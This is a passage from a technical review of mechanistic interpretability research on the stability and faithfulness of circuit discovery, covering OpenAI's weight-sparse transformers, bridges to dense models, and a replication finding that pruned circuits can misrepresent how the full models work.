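Another response is to resample the prompts and keep only the edges with stable results, as Nikankin and colleagues did in the shared task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping the edges that at least two of three searches selected raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely bootstrapping searches and reporting how stable the circuits are.

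Unstable edges matter less for comparisons between models if circuit size stays nearly the same across repeated searches, as it did in Bhaskar and colleagues' searches with Edge Pruning. A study could then report a reliable ratio of circuit sizes, even though any diagram it printed would show only one of many possible circuits.

### Different phrasings of the same task

Paraphrasing may change the circuit because the model handles the new wording differently. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tested this by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group and hardly at all between them.

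Most studies combine such prompts and report one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks to see whether faithfulness would reveal the problem. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and then has to name the contents of a box. They ran EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges:

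| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks works for both, although neither single-task circuit works for the other task. 98% of the mixture circuit's edges were in at least one of the single-task circuits, so the search had mostly merged the two. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

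Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within tasks by writing 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, difficulty or subject matter. They counted a circuit as transferring to another variant if it did about as well there as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 on retrieving the eighth.

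*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a seemingly opposite result. In its main task, copying, the model saw a sequence of words once and had to continue it the second time. The study varied only how common the words were in the training data. It ran three searches for each of five word sets in five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits. The circuits' edges differed somewhat more between word sets than within one, which might suggest that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

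Further tests contradicted that explanation. Edges found for only one word set improved accuracy on the other sets by 81% to 97% as much as on their own set. In the models with at least 160 million parameters, edges shared by at least three of the five sets accounted for almost all of the circuits' performance. When activations were swapped between word sets, at least 94% of the model's outputs were the word that the inserted activation stood for. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three searches on a single word set, yet each circuit worked on the other searches' test data. In a control experiment, small transformers trained to follow two different rules did produce circuits that failed to transfer.

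The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Changing how common a word is leaves the steps of copying intact, but moving from the first item in a list to the eighth may change them. In both studies, overlap is a poor guide to mechanism. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Testing each circuit on the other prompts separates these cases. Even then, a transfer may fail because the 5% limit excluded a few edges needed for the new prompts, not because the model uses a different method.

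Rai and colleagues propose clustering prompts by which edges have high scores, then finding one circuit per cluster. Their program perfectly separated prompts from addition, IOI and other tasks. In the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, it mostly put the two variants in different clusters. For the other 129 pairs, its clusters weren't consistently more informative than random groups.

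Small circuits in models trained for sparsity can also depend on phrasing, even though a model with few connections has less room for redundant methods. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tested the weight-sparse models from Gao and colleagues on two Python tasks and found that different templates still activated different circuits. The overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, to a similar extent in one of the two tasks. The sparser models may have been reusing more of their parts for everything.

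### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Even with fixed prompts, a search may have many acceptable circuits to find. Chen and colleagues looked for them by training on/off switches for the edges of GPT-2 small, with an added penalty for any edge that an earlier circuit had used. They set removed edges to zero, so each circuit had to work on its own. For IOI, they found two circuits that always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

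Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit across twenty searches. Twenty searches that differed only in their random starting points had just 20 edges in common, so the penalty was not the main reason for the small overlap.

Chen and colleagues explain this mathematically. If edges contribute roughly additively to the output, different sets of edges can add up to the same total. For example, if four edges contribute 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the logit difference, the first and last together contribute 4, and so do the middle two. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of edges, so a large model will inevitably have different sets with nearly equal totals.

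Their completeness test casts doubt on their conclusion that a model contains many mechanisms for a task, all active in normal operation. When they removed either circuit, the rest of the model chose the right name only about 46% of the time, even though it still contained more than 90% of the other circuit's edges. If the two circuits were independent mechanisms working in parallel, the remaining one should have kept the model accurate. Either the 96 edges they share are essential, or each circuit works only when most of the model is switched off.

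Another result suggests that circuits can succeed in unnatural ways. The 11 edges common to all twenty circuits were more than 90% accurate on their own, and a search among them found a circuit of three edges that was 86.7% accurate. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to one head in layer 10, then to the output. That head is one of the negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which lower the score of the name they attend to. In the full model, it normally works against the right answer. In the three-edge circuit, its other inputs are set to zero, so it probably attends equally to all earlier tokens. It would then lower the score of the name that appears twice more than the score of the other name, which is the right answer.

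Even these three edges aren't necessary. When Chen and colleagues split the IOI sentences by the order of the names and excluded all three edges, they still found working circuits for each half.

The three-edge circuit also shows how strongly size depends on the required performance. Circuits with 99.6% accuracy averaged about 930 edges, while three edges were enough for 86.7%. Requiring a circuit to match more of the model's behaviour leaves fewer alternatives. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with only the task's correct answers as the target, the lowest Jaccard index between any two IOI circuits was 0.06. With the model's full output distribution as the target, it was 0.34. They attribute the greater stability to edges that serve the output in general rather than the task. Matching the model's output is still a reasonable requirement for anyone who wants to know how the model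 behaves.

### Circuits that aren't specific to their task

Removing a circuit usually harms its task, but it might harm every other task too. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They selected the highest-scoring 10% of nodes for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then defined a task's circuit as the nodes selected for at least half of its prompts.

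They set each circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks. The specificity gap is the damage to a task from removing its own circuit minus the average damage from removing the other five. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the others lowers it by 50 on average, the gap is 10 points. They also measured consistency, the share of each prompt's selected nodes that belong to the task's circuit. These are the results with EAP-IG:

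| Nodes | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers recur from prompt to prompt but are hardly specific to their task, since removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur across prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) gave the same pattern, with gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. In one model, circuits of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits.

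The overlap comes mainly from MLP layers. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. The search method affected the circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

Li and Subramani acknowledge that the model may really share parts across tasks. Reusing general machinery for looking up or combining information may help a model generalise. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing an equal number of random components of the same kinds, so the parts do matter. But researchers need to check whether other tasks use the same parts before calling them "the addition circuit".

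The low consistency of neurons doesn't refute the 200-neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is more than 20,000, and the few ranked highest may be more stable than the rest. Arora and colleagues also searched each sentence type separately, so the prompts in each search varied less.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

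Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how often choosing by faithfulness selects the worse of two circuits of equal size. They calculated faithfulness from the KL divergence between the circuit's and the full model's outputs on 100 prompts. To determine which circuit was worse, they ran both on 100 new prompts, replacing everything outside each circuit with activations from other prompts. The worse circuit was the one whose answers matched the full model's less often, where matching the model's mistakes also counted. For the greater-than task, it was the one that gave fewer valid answers.

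Each search method produced up to 30 circuits for each of four language-model tasks: IOI, greater-than, and the completion of acronyms and Python documentation. Within each task and method, Geng and colleagues compared every pair:

| Search method | Pairs in which faithfulness preferred the worse circuit | Average loss of agreement in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
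| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Subnetwork probing with edge switches | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

These losses are small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so chance may explain some of the reversals. Scores based on logit or probability differences had similar error rates.

The definition of "worse" also explains part of the result, because faithfulness and the agreement test can rank circuits differently without faithfulness being wrong. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.02 but picks the other answer. A circuit that gives them 99% and 1% picks the model's answer but has a divergence of 1.18. The 49–51 circuit scores better on faithfulness, while the 99–1 circuit scores better on agreement even though its confidence is far from the model's.

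The errors were more serious when the team calculated faithfulness with other replacement values. In one experiment, they swapped components in and out of the published greater-than circuit to create alternatives of the same size. With zeros as replacements, choosing the circuit with higher faithfulness meant choosing the worse one in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. The agreement test still used activations from other prompts, so this result partly reflects how poorly performance under one kind of ablation predicts performance under another.

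Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong preference to replacing a circuit's surroundings, which still supply inputs to its components. In 100 pairs of circuits where the wrong preference had persisted on new prompts, they restored some of those outside inputs to their normal values for both circuits. They tried up to 50 random selections of inputs per pair and checked the successful ones on separate prompts. The preference reversed in 96 pairs, and in 60 of them restoring about 5% of the groups of outside inputs was enough. This is good evidence that faithfulness partly measures how well a circuit tolerates unusual inputs, at least in the persistent cases they selected. Comparisons between models face the same risk, since training may change how well a model's components tolerate such inputs.

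### Statistical tests and proofs

Statistical tests like those in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* make claims about a circuit more precise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of this kind. But Méloux and colleagues point out that the tests take the circuit as given, so they don't measure whether another sample would have produced a different one.

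A stricter approach is to prove that a circuit works for a whole range of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with neural network verifiers, programs that calculate guaranteed bounds on a network's output. One of their guarantees is

$$\| f_C(z) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z - x\| \le \epsilon,$$

where $f_G$ is the full model and $f_C$ is the circuit with everything outside it held at fixed values. Within a distance $\epsilon$ of the input $x$, the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. To prove this, Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, then have the verifier bound the difference between the two outputs.

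Another guarantee is that the circuit stays close to the model when the components outside it are given any set of activations they could take on inputs in a chosen region. This addresses part of the problem that Miller and colleagues raised, because the result no longer depends on which of those activations the experimenter picks as replacements.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". In their toy example, a model outputs $x_2$ by combining six components with exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Component $v_1$ computes $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ both compute $x_1$. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ works because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel out. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, so it counts as minimal under a test that removes components one at a time. But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$,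 which works alone.

A search that repeats until no single component can be removed may need a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of components. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, that is about a billion checks, each needing its own proof. The published experiments used standard vision models from verification research, not language models. In those models, tiny changes to the input could break circuits judged faithful by ordinary sampling.

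Proving a circuit correct doesn't make it unique, either. In the toy example, a fourth component, $v_4$, computes $x_1$ XOR $x_2$. Combining it with $v_2$ cancels $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$, so $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is also exactly correct, though it shares no components with $\{v_1\}$.

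## Weight-sparse transformers compared with pruned dense models

Giving a model fewer connections is one way to leave a search fewer circuits to choose from. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with their weight-sparse transformers. Their study, released in November 2025 and presented at ICML in 2026, is the fullest published comparison between such models and pruned dense ones.

### Training with few weights

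In a dense network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes a sparse alternative with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

The models follow GPT-2's design with small changes. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions. They learn from Python code that GPT-4 models wrote, part of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Each training step makes an ordinary update and then a cut:

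$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{TopK}_k\,(W + \Delta W).$$

Here $W$ is a weight matrix and $\Delta W$ is the optimiser's update to it. TopK keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0, and $k$ is 2. If the update adds 0.5 to the third weight and leaves the others unchanged, TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.5 and sets −0.4 to zero. A weight at zero can become nonzero again because the optimiser still calculates gradients for every weight.

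Training starts with a dense model and lowers $k$ steadily over the first half of the run, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, which ends at about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. On the half-run schedule, a matrix with a million weights and a final $k$ of 1,000 still has about half its weights nonzero after a quarter of the run.

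The models also have mild activation sparsity. Wherever the team defines nodes, such as at the neurons of an MLP layer, the models keep only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values for each token. The team found that some activation sparsity improves the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but too much worsens it.

One component, a lookup table, stays dense. It adds a score to each possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens usually follow which. Its role is easy to describe, even though a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens gives it about 4.2 million entries.

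### The comparison and its result

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. These are five of them:

| What the model has to track | Possible continuations |
|---|---|
| Which quotation mark opened a string | Single or double quotation mark |
| Whether a variable holds a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
| Whether a list is flat or nested | `]` or `]]` |
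| Whether a file's name suggests reading or writing | `'r'` or `'w'` |
| Whether a loop has one variable or two | `range` or `enumerate` |

With the models matched on pretraining loss and a target task loss of 0.15, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two answers has a task loss of 0.69. The ratio of edge counts stayed about the same at higher and lower target losses. In both models, adding edges could make the circuits more accurate.

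The figure of 16 is the geometric mean of the ratios for each task. Circuits 4 times smaller on one task and 64 times smaller on another would also average out to 16, so the gain could vary widely between tasks.

Part of the difference comes from how the team counts edges. The algorithm removes whole nodes, so every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge. If a dense circuit keeps 20 reads from the residual stream and 10 neurons in the next MLP layer, it has about 200 edges there, because almost every read connects to every neuron. A sparse circuit with the same 30 nodes might have 15 edges. Some of the 200 weights may hardly matter, but the algorithm can't remove them without removing a whole node. Gao and colleagues write that pruning edges directly would be better. Doing so would probably help the dense model more, narrowing the gap.

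The team tested whether the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient by ablating only each circuit's nodes in the sparse model. Performance on the task collapsed, and ablating larger circuits reduced it slightly more. This rules out an intact backup elsewhere in the model, but removing one indispensable node is enough to break a task, so the result doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the model uses.

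### Capability against circuit size

At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but reduces its predictive ability. To improve both, Gao and colleagues made the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant.

A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has more possible positions for them. Specifying one position among a thousand takes about 10 bits, while specifying one among a million takes about 20. The wider model can therefore express more, and each of its neurons has fewer connections. The experiments covered models with roughly 1 million to 15 million nonzero weights and up to about 2 billion weights in total.

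Training on more data lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger. The team also hasn't found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, so the favourable trend holds only within a narrow range of small models.

### How a sparse model closes a string

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the team interpreted three circuits by hand, in two sparse models, and spent about one researcher-day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, so the results show what is possible in good cases.

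The simplest circuit closes a string with the right quotation mark. After an opening such as `print("`, the model has to produce a double quotation mark at the end of the string, however many tokens come in between. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which the team could draw in full. It uses five dimensions of the residual stream (the paper calls them channels), two neurons in the first MLP layer and one attention head in a later layer. It works as follows:

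1. The encoding of the opening token puts single quotation marks on one channel and double ones on another.
2. The two neurons turn these signals into two new ones. A "quote detector" is positive for either mark, and a "quote type classifier" is positive for double and negative for single.
3. At the end of the string, the attention head searches for the detector's signal. It ignores the words of the string and attends to the opening mark.
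4. The head copies the classifier's value from that position, and its sign decides which mark the model predicts.

Suppose the string so far has 20 tokens, and the opening mark has an attention score of 6 while every other token has 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, giving the opening mark $e^6/(e^6+19)$, or about 96% of the attention. If the classifier is +1 for double and −1 for single, the head writes about +0.96 or −0.96.

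The explanation treats the head's query as a constant. Gao and colleagues tested this on the full pretraining data. Holding the query constant raised the loss 18% as much as setting it to zero did, so the simplification is good but not exact.

The team also looked at how the circuit connects to the rest of the model. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The team thinks the connections are few enough that someone could find this circuit by reading the weights, without first choosing a task. The channel that receives the head's output also has a clear meaning outside the task. Across the pretraining data, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The team picked this node as a good example, and not all nodes have such a clear meaning.

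### Counting brackets, and the errors this predicts

In the bracket task, the model must decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found uses an average instead of a count of the brackets. In layer 2, a value channel in one attention head responds to every opening bracket. The head's query is close to zero, so the head attends about equally to all tokens and writes the average of this signal, which is the share of tokens so far that are opening brackets. The model uses this share as a measure of nesting depth.

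A head in layer 4 converts this measure into a yes-or-no answer. It has an attention sink, a learned constant that can draw attention away from the tokens. When the depth signal is weak, almost all the attention goes to the sink and the head writes nothing. When the signal is strong enough, attention shifts to the tokens and the head makes the model more likely to output two brackets.

Suppose the code has 20 tokens so far and the threshold is 0.07. A flat list has one opening bracket, so the average is 0.05 and the model closes with one bracket. A nested list that opens with two brackets has an average of 0.10, so the model closes with two.

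Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of mistake from the model's use of an average instead of a count. First, an unmatched opening bracket in a comment above a flat list can push the average over the threshold, for example to 2/25, or 0.08. The sparse model did close such a list with two brackets. Second, the average falls as a nested list gets longer, so two opening brackets in 60 tokens give only 0.03. As the team lengthened the lists, the depth signal weakened and the unpruned model began to answer with one bracket.

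They found that long lists also cause errors in dense models of similar capability. This is the study's most interesting evidence that a circuit in a sparse model can help explain ordinary models, since nobody had to find the corresponding circuit in the dense model. The result is consistent with dense models also averaging over the context. But a dense model could make bracket errors on long lists for other reasons, so the shared error doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

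The bracket circuit is also more complicated than its diagram of 7 nodes and 4 edges. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The simplified account leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more edges. The team removed some of these parts by hand and scaled up the remaining signals to compensate.

Gao and colleagues argue that the removed parts were redundant. One of these parts mostly amplifies the depth signal. Setting its output to zero raised the pretraining loss by 0.004, while replacing it with a linear function of the earlier signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely, and they doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task.

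Their third circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` holds a set or a string. Where the code creates the variable, one attention head copies the variable's name onto the token for its initial value. Later, a second head uses that name to find the token and copies the value's type to where the model uses it. The explanation covers seven channels in two heads, and the team calls the circuit only partly interpretable. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* provides the weights of the model behind the bracket and variable circuits, so others can check these explanations.

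### Reading single weights without choosing a task

If sparse models are clearer, researchers should be able to interpret their weights without starting from a task or a pruned circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on one of the released OpenAI models and three others.

Researchers set a single MLP weight to zero, ran the model on a large body of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then described those places by writing up to 100 short programs, each of which predicts whether the weight matters at a given token. For example, one weight mattered around speech verbs such as "called" and "shouted".

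Scoring a description of a weight involves removing the weight, then restoring it only where the description applies and, separately, only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it where the description applies leaves the loss 0.002 above normal, which recovers 80% of the damage. Restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.009 above normal, which recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. To pass, a description must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all tokens, because a description that always applied would recover all the damage.

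These are the shares of nonzero weights whose descriptions reliably passed on new text:

| Model | Training | Interpretable weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | General text | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Their results support Gao and colleagues' claim without relying on the pruning algorithm. The test addresses only when a weight matters, though, not what it contributes. It also favours models in which single weights have large effects, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found very few such weights in the dense models. Even in OpenAI's sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description.

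### Bridges to an existing dense model

The circuits described so far all come from models that nobody would use in practice. To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and linked the two with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps them back. It is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's channels.

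The training has to make the two models work in corresponding steps, since otherwise the sparse one could reach the same answers in its own way. One penalty applies when the translated activations differ from the real ones. Two more come from hybrid runs that start in one model and finish in the other. For runs that start in the dense model, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dense}\to\text{sparse}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\Big(y^{\text{dense}},\; S_{\ge i}\big(f_i(h_i^{\text{dense}})\big)\Big),$$

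where $h_i^{\text{dense}}$ is the dense model's residual stream before layer $i$, $f_i$ is the encoder at that point, and $S_{\ge i}$ runs the rest of the sparse model. The result should match the dense model's normal output, $y^{\text{dense}}$. The other penalty does the same for runs that start in the sparse model. Ideally, the team would train on every mixture of layers from the two models, but eight layers already allow 256 mixtures. They use only runs that switch once.

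The team tested the bridges on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. For the string task, they found a channel in the sparse model's circuit that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave both models a double-quoted string, calculated how this channel would change for a single-quoted one, and used the bridge to translate the change into the dense model's activations. As they increased the size of the change, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

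In the other task, a line ending in `while True` needs a colon, and one ending in `return True` needs a new line. One channel in the sparse model tracks whether a line began with `if`, `while` or `except`. Changing it through the bridge made the dense model more likely to add a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results show that the dense model has a direction in its activations that affects the choice of quotation mark and that the sparse model can help find it, but not that the dense model computes this information through the same circuit as the sparse model. The researchers also chose the channels by hand, and both tasks are very simple.

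Indirect evidence suggests that the two kinds of model behave alike. Gao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the losses of a sparse and a dense model on individual tokens. The correlation was 0.94 for two dense models that differed only in their random initialization. So sparse and dense models tend to have high losses on the same tokens, though different mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

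*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses a different method to find circuits in dense models. As its title indicates, it decomposes weights into sparse parts.

### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. The comparison of circuit sizes holds loss constant, so the sparse model uses much more compute than the dense one. With equal compute, the dense model would be far more capable.

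The main cause is hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Processors also support a regular pattern of two zeros in every four weights, but this at most doubles the speed. Even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra space for wiring, so Gao and colleagues believe sparse models cannot match dense ones in efficiency.

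Some of the waste could be avoidable, because many neurons in the sparse models go dead during training and the optimiser still stores and updates values for every weight, including the zeros. But better software wouldn't remove the hardware limit, and the team doesn't expect anyone to train frontier models this way.

OpenAI proposes two uses of weight-sparse transformers that need less compute. One is to train a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, its 2020 model. The circuits in these models could suggest what to look for in larger ones. The other is to train a sparse model, bridged to a frontier model, on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception. OpenAI also mentions developing more efficient ways to train models for interpretability.

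### What the team concedes about its circuits

Gao and colleagues accept that circuit size is only a proxy for how well a person can understand a model. In more complex tasks, a concept is often still spread over several nodes that also do other work, though much less than in dense models. Explaining when a node is active may also not be enough, because how strongly it activates can matter. The bracket circuit's depth signal, for example, has different values outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one.

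To test how often activations in a circuit act as binary features, the researchers replaced each activation with one of two values, depending on whether it was above or below a threshold. Many circuits still worked. Models with more nonzero weights generally tolerated the change better but had larger circuits, so judging interpretability by circuit size favours different models than judging it by this test.

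The circuits also don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, even the test's requirement for irrelevant parts was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The team argues that replacing activations with their mean is still reasonable, because unnatural activations should harm a circuit far more often than help it. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* mostly reproduces the size difference on English text but disputes that the pruned circuits show how the models work.

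It is also unclear whether the approach would make complicated behaviour understandable. At this level of detail, a capable model's circuit for a complex task would be enormous even if every node were easy to interpret. The researchers expect that people would need AI tools to read it, and acknowledge that some behaviour may have no simple description.

### The case against circuits of learned features

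Gao and colleagues accept this drawback because they think sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which can already produce readable circuits from dense models, leave too much unexplained. They write that the circuits of Marks and colleagues need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour. Attribution graphs also leave a gap in attention, and Gao and colleagues add that the connections between transcoder features are noisy when calculated across all text, which is why clean graphs cover single prompts. Later work by Kamath and colleagues traces attention through features, but the results are rarely simple because many heads contribute.

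In a short summary of the paper, Gao and colleagues contrast this with their own circuits, which apply to a whole task and are detailed down to single neurons and attention channels. Some are small enough to draw in full on a whiteboard. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* argues more broadly that complete mechanistic explanations are worth pursuing, even though some researchers have turned to methods with quicker benefits.

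The objections are fair, but the two approaches have succeeded on very different problems. Attribution graphs have partly explained how a publicly used model adds numbers, while the sparse circuits explain how small models finish lines of Python. Gao and colleagues also got their 16-fold figure by pruning the dense model's own neurons and channels, so it doesn't measure how a weight-sparse model compares with the best feature circuit for the same dense model and task.

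## Whether small circuits reflect the model or the pruning

A 16-fold difference in circuit size matters only if the pruned circuits work the way the full models do. Jacob Drori of the Anthropic Fellows Program checked this by repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment on English text. In the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori reproduced most of the size difference but found circuits that behave differently from the full models.

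### The replication

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on simple stories. One was dense, with 1.4 million weights. The other three were wider but had only 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their total. The pruning algorithm was close to the original, except that it set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average. Each example below ends with the answer that the model has to give:

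| Task | Example | Sparse models with smaller circuits than the dense one |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "when mia was at the park, she" | All three |
| Simplified IOI | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" | All three |
| Question mark or full stop | "why do you want that key?" | Two of three, by a smaller margin |

Drori's replication is more informative than an exact repeat because it measures circuits in nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues count edges. A sparse model's circuit could have few edges just because the model has few weights, but having few weights wouldn't automatically reduce the number of nodes. However, the models were only loosely matched, since Drori didn't give them equal numbers of nonzero weights.

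### Where the circuits and the models disagree

To see what pruning could produce without a real mechanism, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the "right" answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. With its answer added, a prompt reads "when leo went to the woods, is", which no story would contain. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a typical probability above 95% for the nonsense answer. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

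There are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from a model with 10,000, and training on the answers rewards any choice that works. The nonsense circuit probably uses a real signal, because the model does need to distinguish male from female names, and the mask may only have had to connect that signal to the wrong words. The nonsense task also needed three times as many nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. But finding a circuit of a few dozen nodes is not enough to show that the model performs the task.

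Earlier studies found that masks can extract working subnetworks even from models with random weights. The better-known lottery ticket hypothesis instead concerns small subnetworks of an untrained model that reach good accuracy after being trained on their own. To control for this effect of masking when comparing circuit sizes, a researcher would need to repeat the search with random weights in both the sparse and the dense model, since the search may find working subnetworks more easily in one than in the other.

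Drori also compared what the same parts do before and after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the end of a pronoun prompt to the name. The pruned circuit contains none of the nodes that set this head's attention, so the head attends equally to every token, and the circuit doesn't show how the full model finds the name. The circuit still works because its remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the prompt contains little except the name.

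Some nodes play a different role in the pruned circuit than in the full model. One node in the IOI circuit is negative for female names, but in the full model it is positive for male names. This could be a fairly harmless shift. If the node's values in the full model are 2 for male names and 0 for female names, deleting an input that adds 2 for every name would leave 0 and −2, which still separates the two groups. Two other changes are harder to explain as harmless. In one circuit, a node's value at the end of the prompt depends on the gender of the first name, and this dependence serves to lower the score of "him". In the full model, the node's value there doesn't depend on the first name. Another node detects questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

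The clearest failure involved prompts that the search hadn't used. In the simplified IOI task, the pronoun refers to the first name. The pruning prompts always paired a male name with a female one, so two rules fit them equally well: use the first name's gender, or use the opposite of the second name's gender. The second rule is always wrong when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of mixed pairs and 81% of same-gender pairs, so it must mostly use the first rule.

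Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so they had captured only the second rule. The model may contain traces of this rule, but it can't be the main way the model does the task. The runs used identical settings, so whether a researcher got the right explanation depended on chance.

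### The normalisation loophole

Part of the problem may come from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Pruning removes most of what components write to the stream, which shrinks the divisor and amplifies whatever is left.

Suppose eight nodes in the full model each add 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer, and the final divisor is 10. The signal after division is 4/10 = 0.4. A circuit that keeps only two of these nodes adds 1, but if its divisor has fallen to 2, its signal is 1/2 = 0.5. The circuit then appears to do better than the full model with a quarter of the nodes, although its signal would be only 0.1 with the original divisor.

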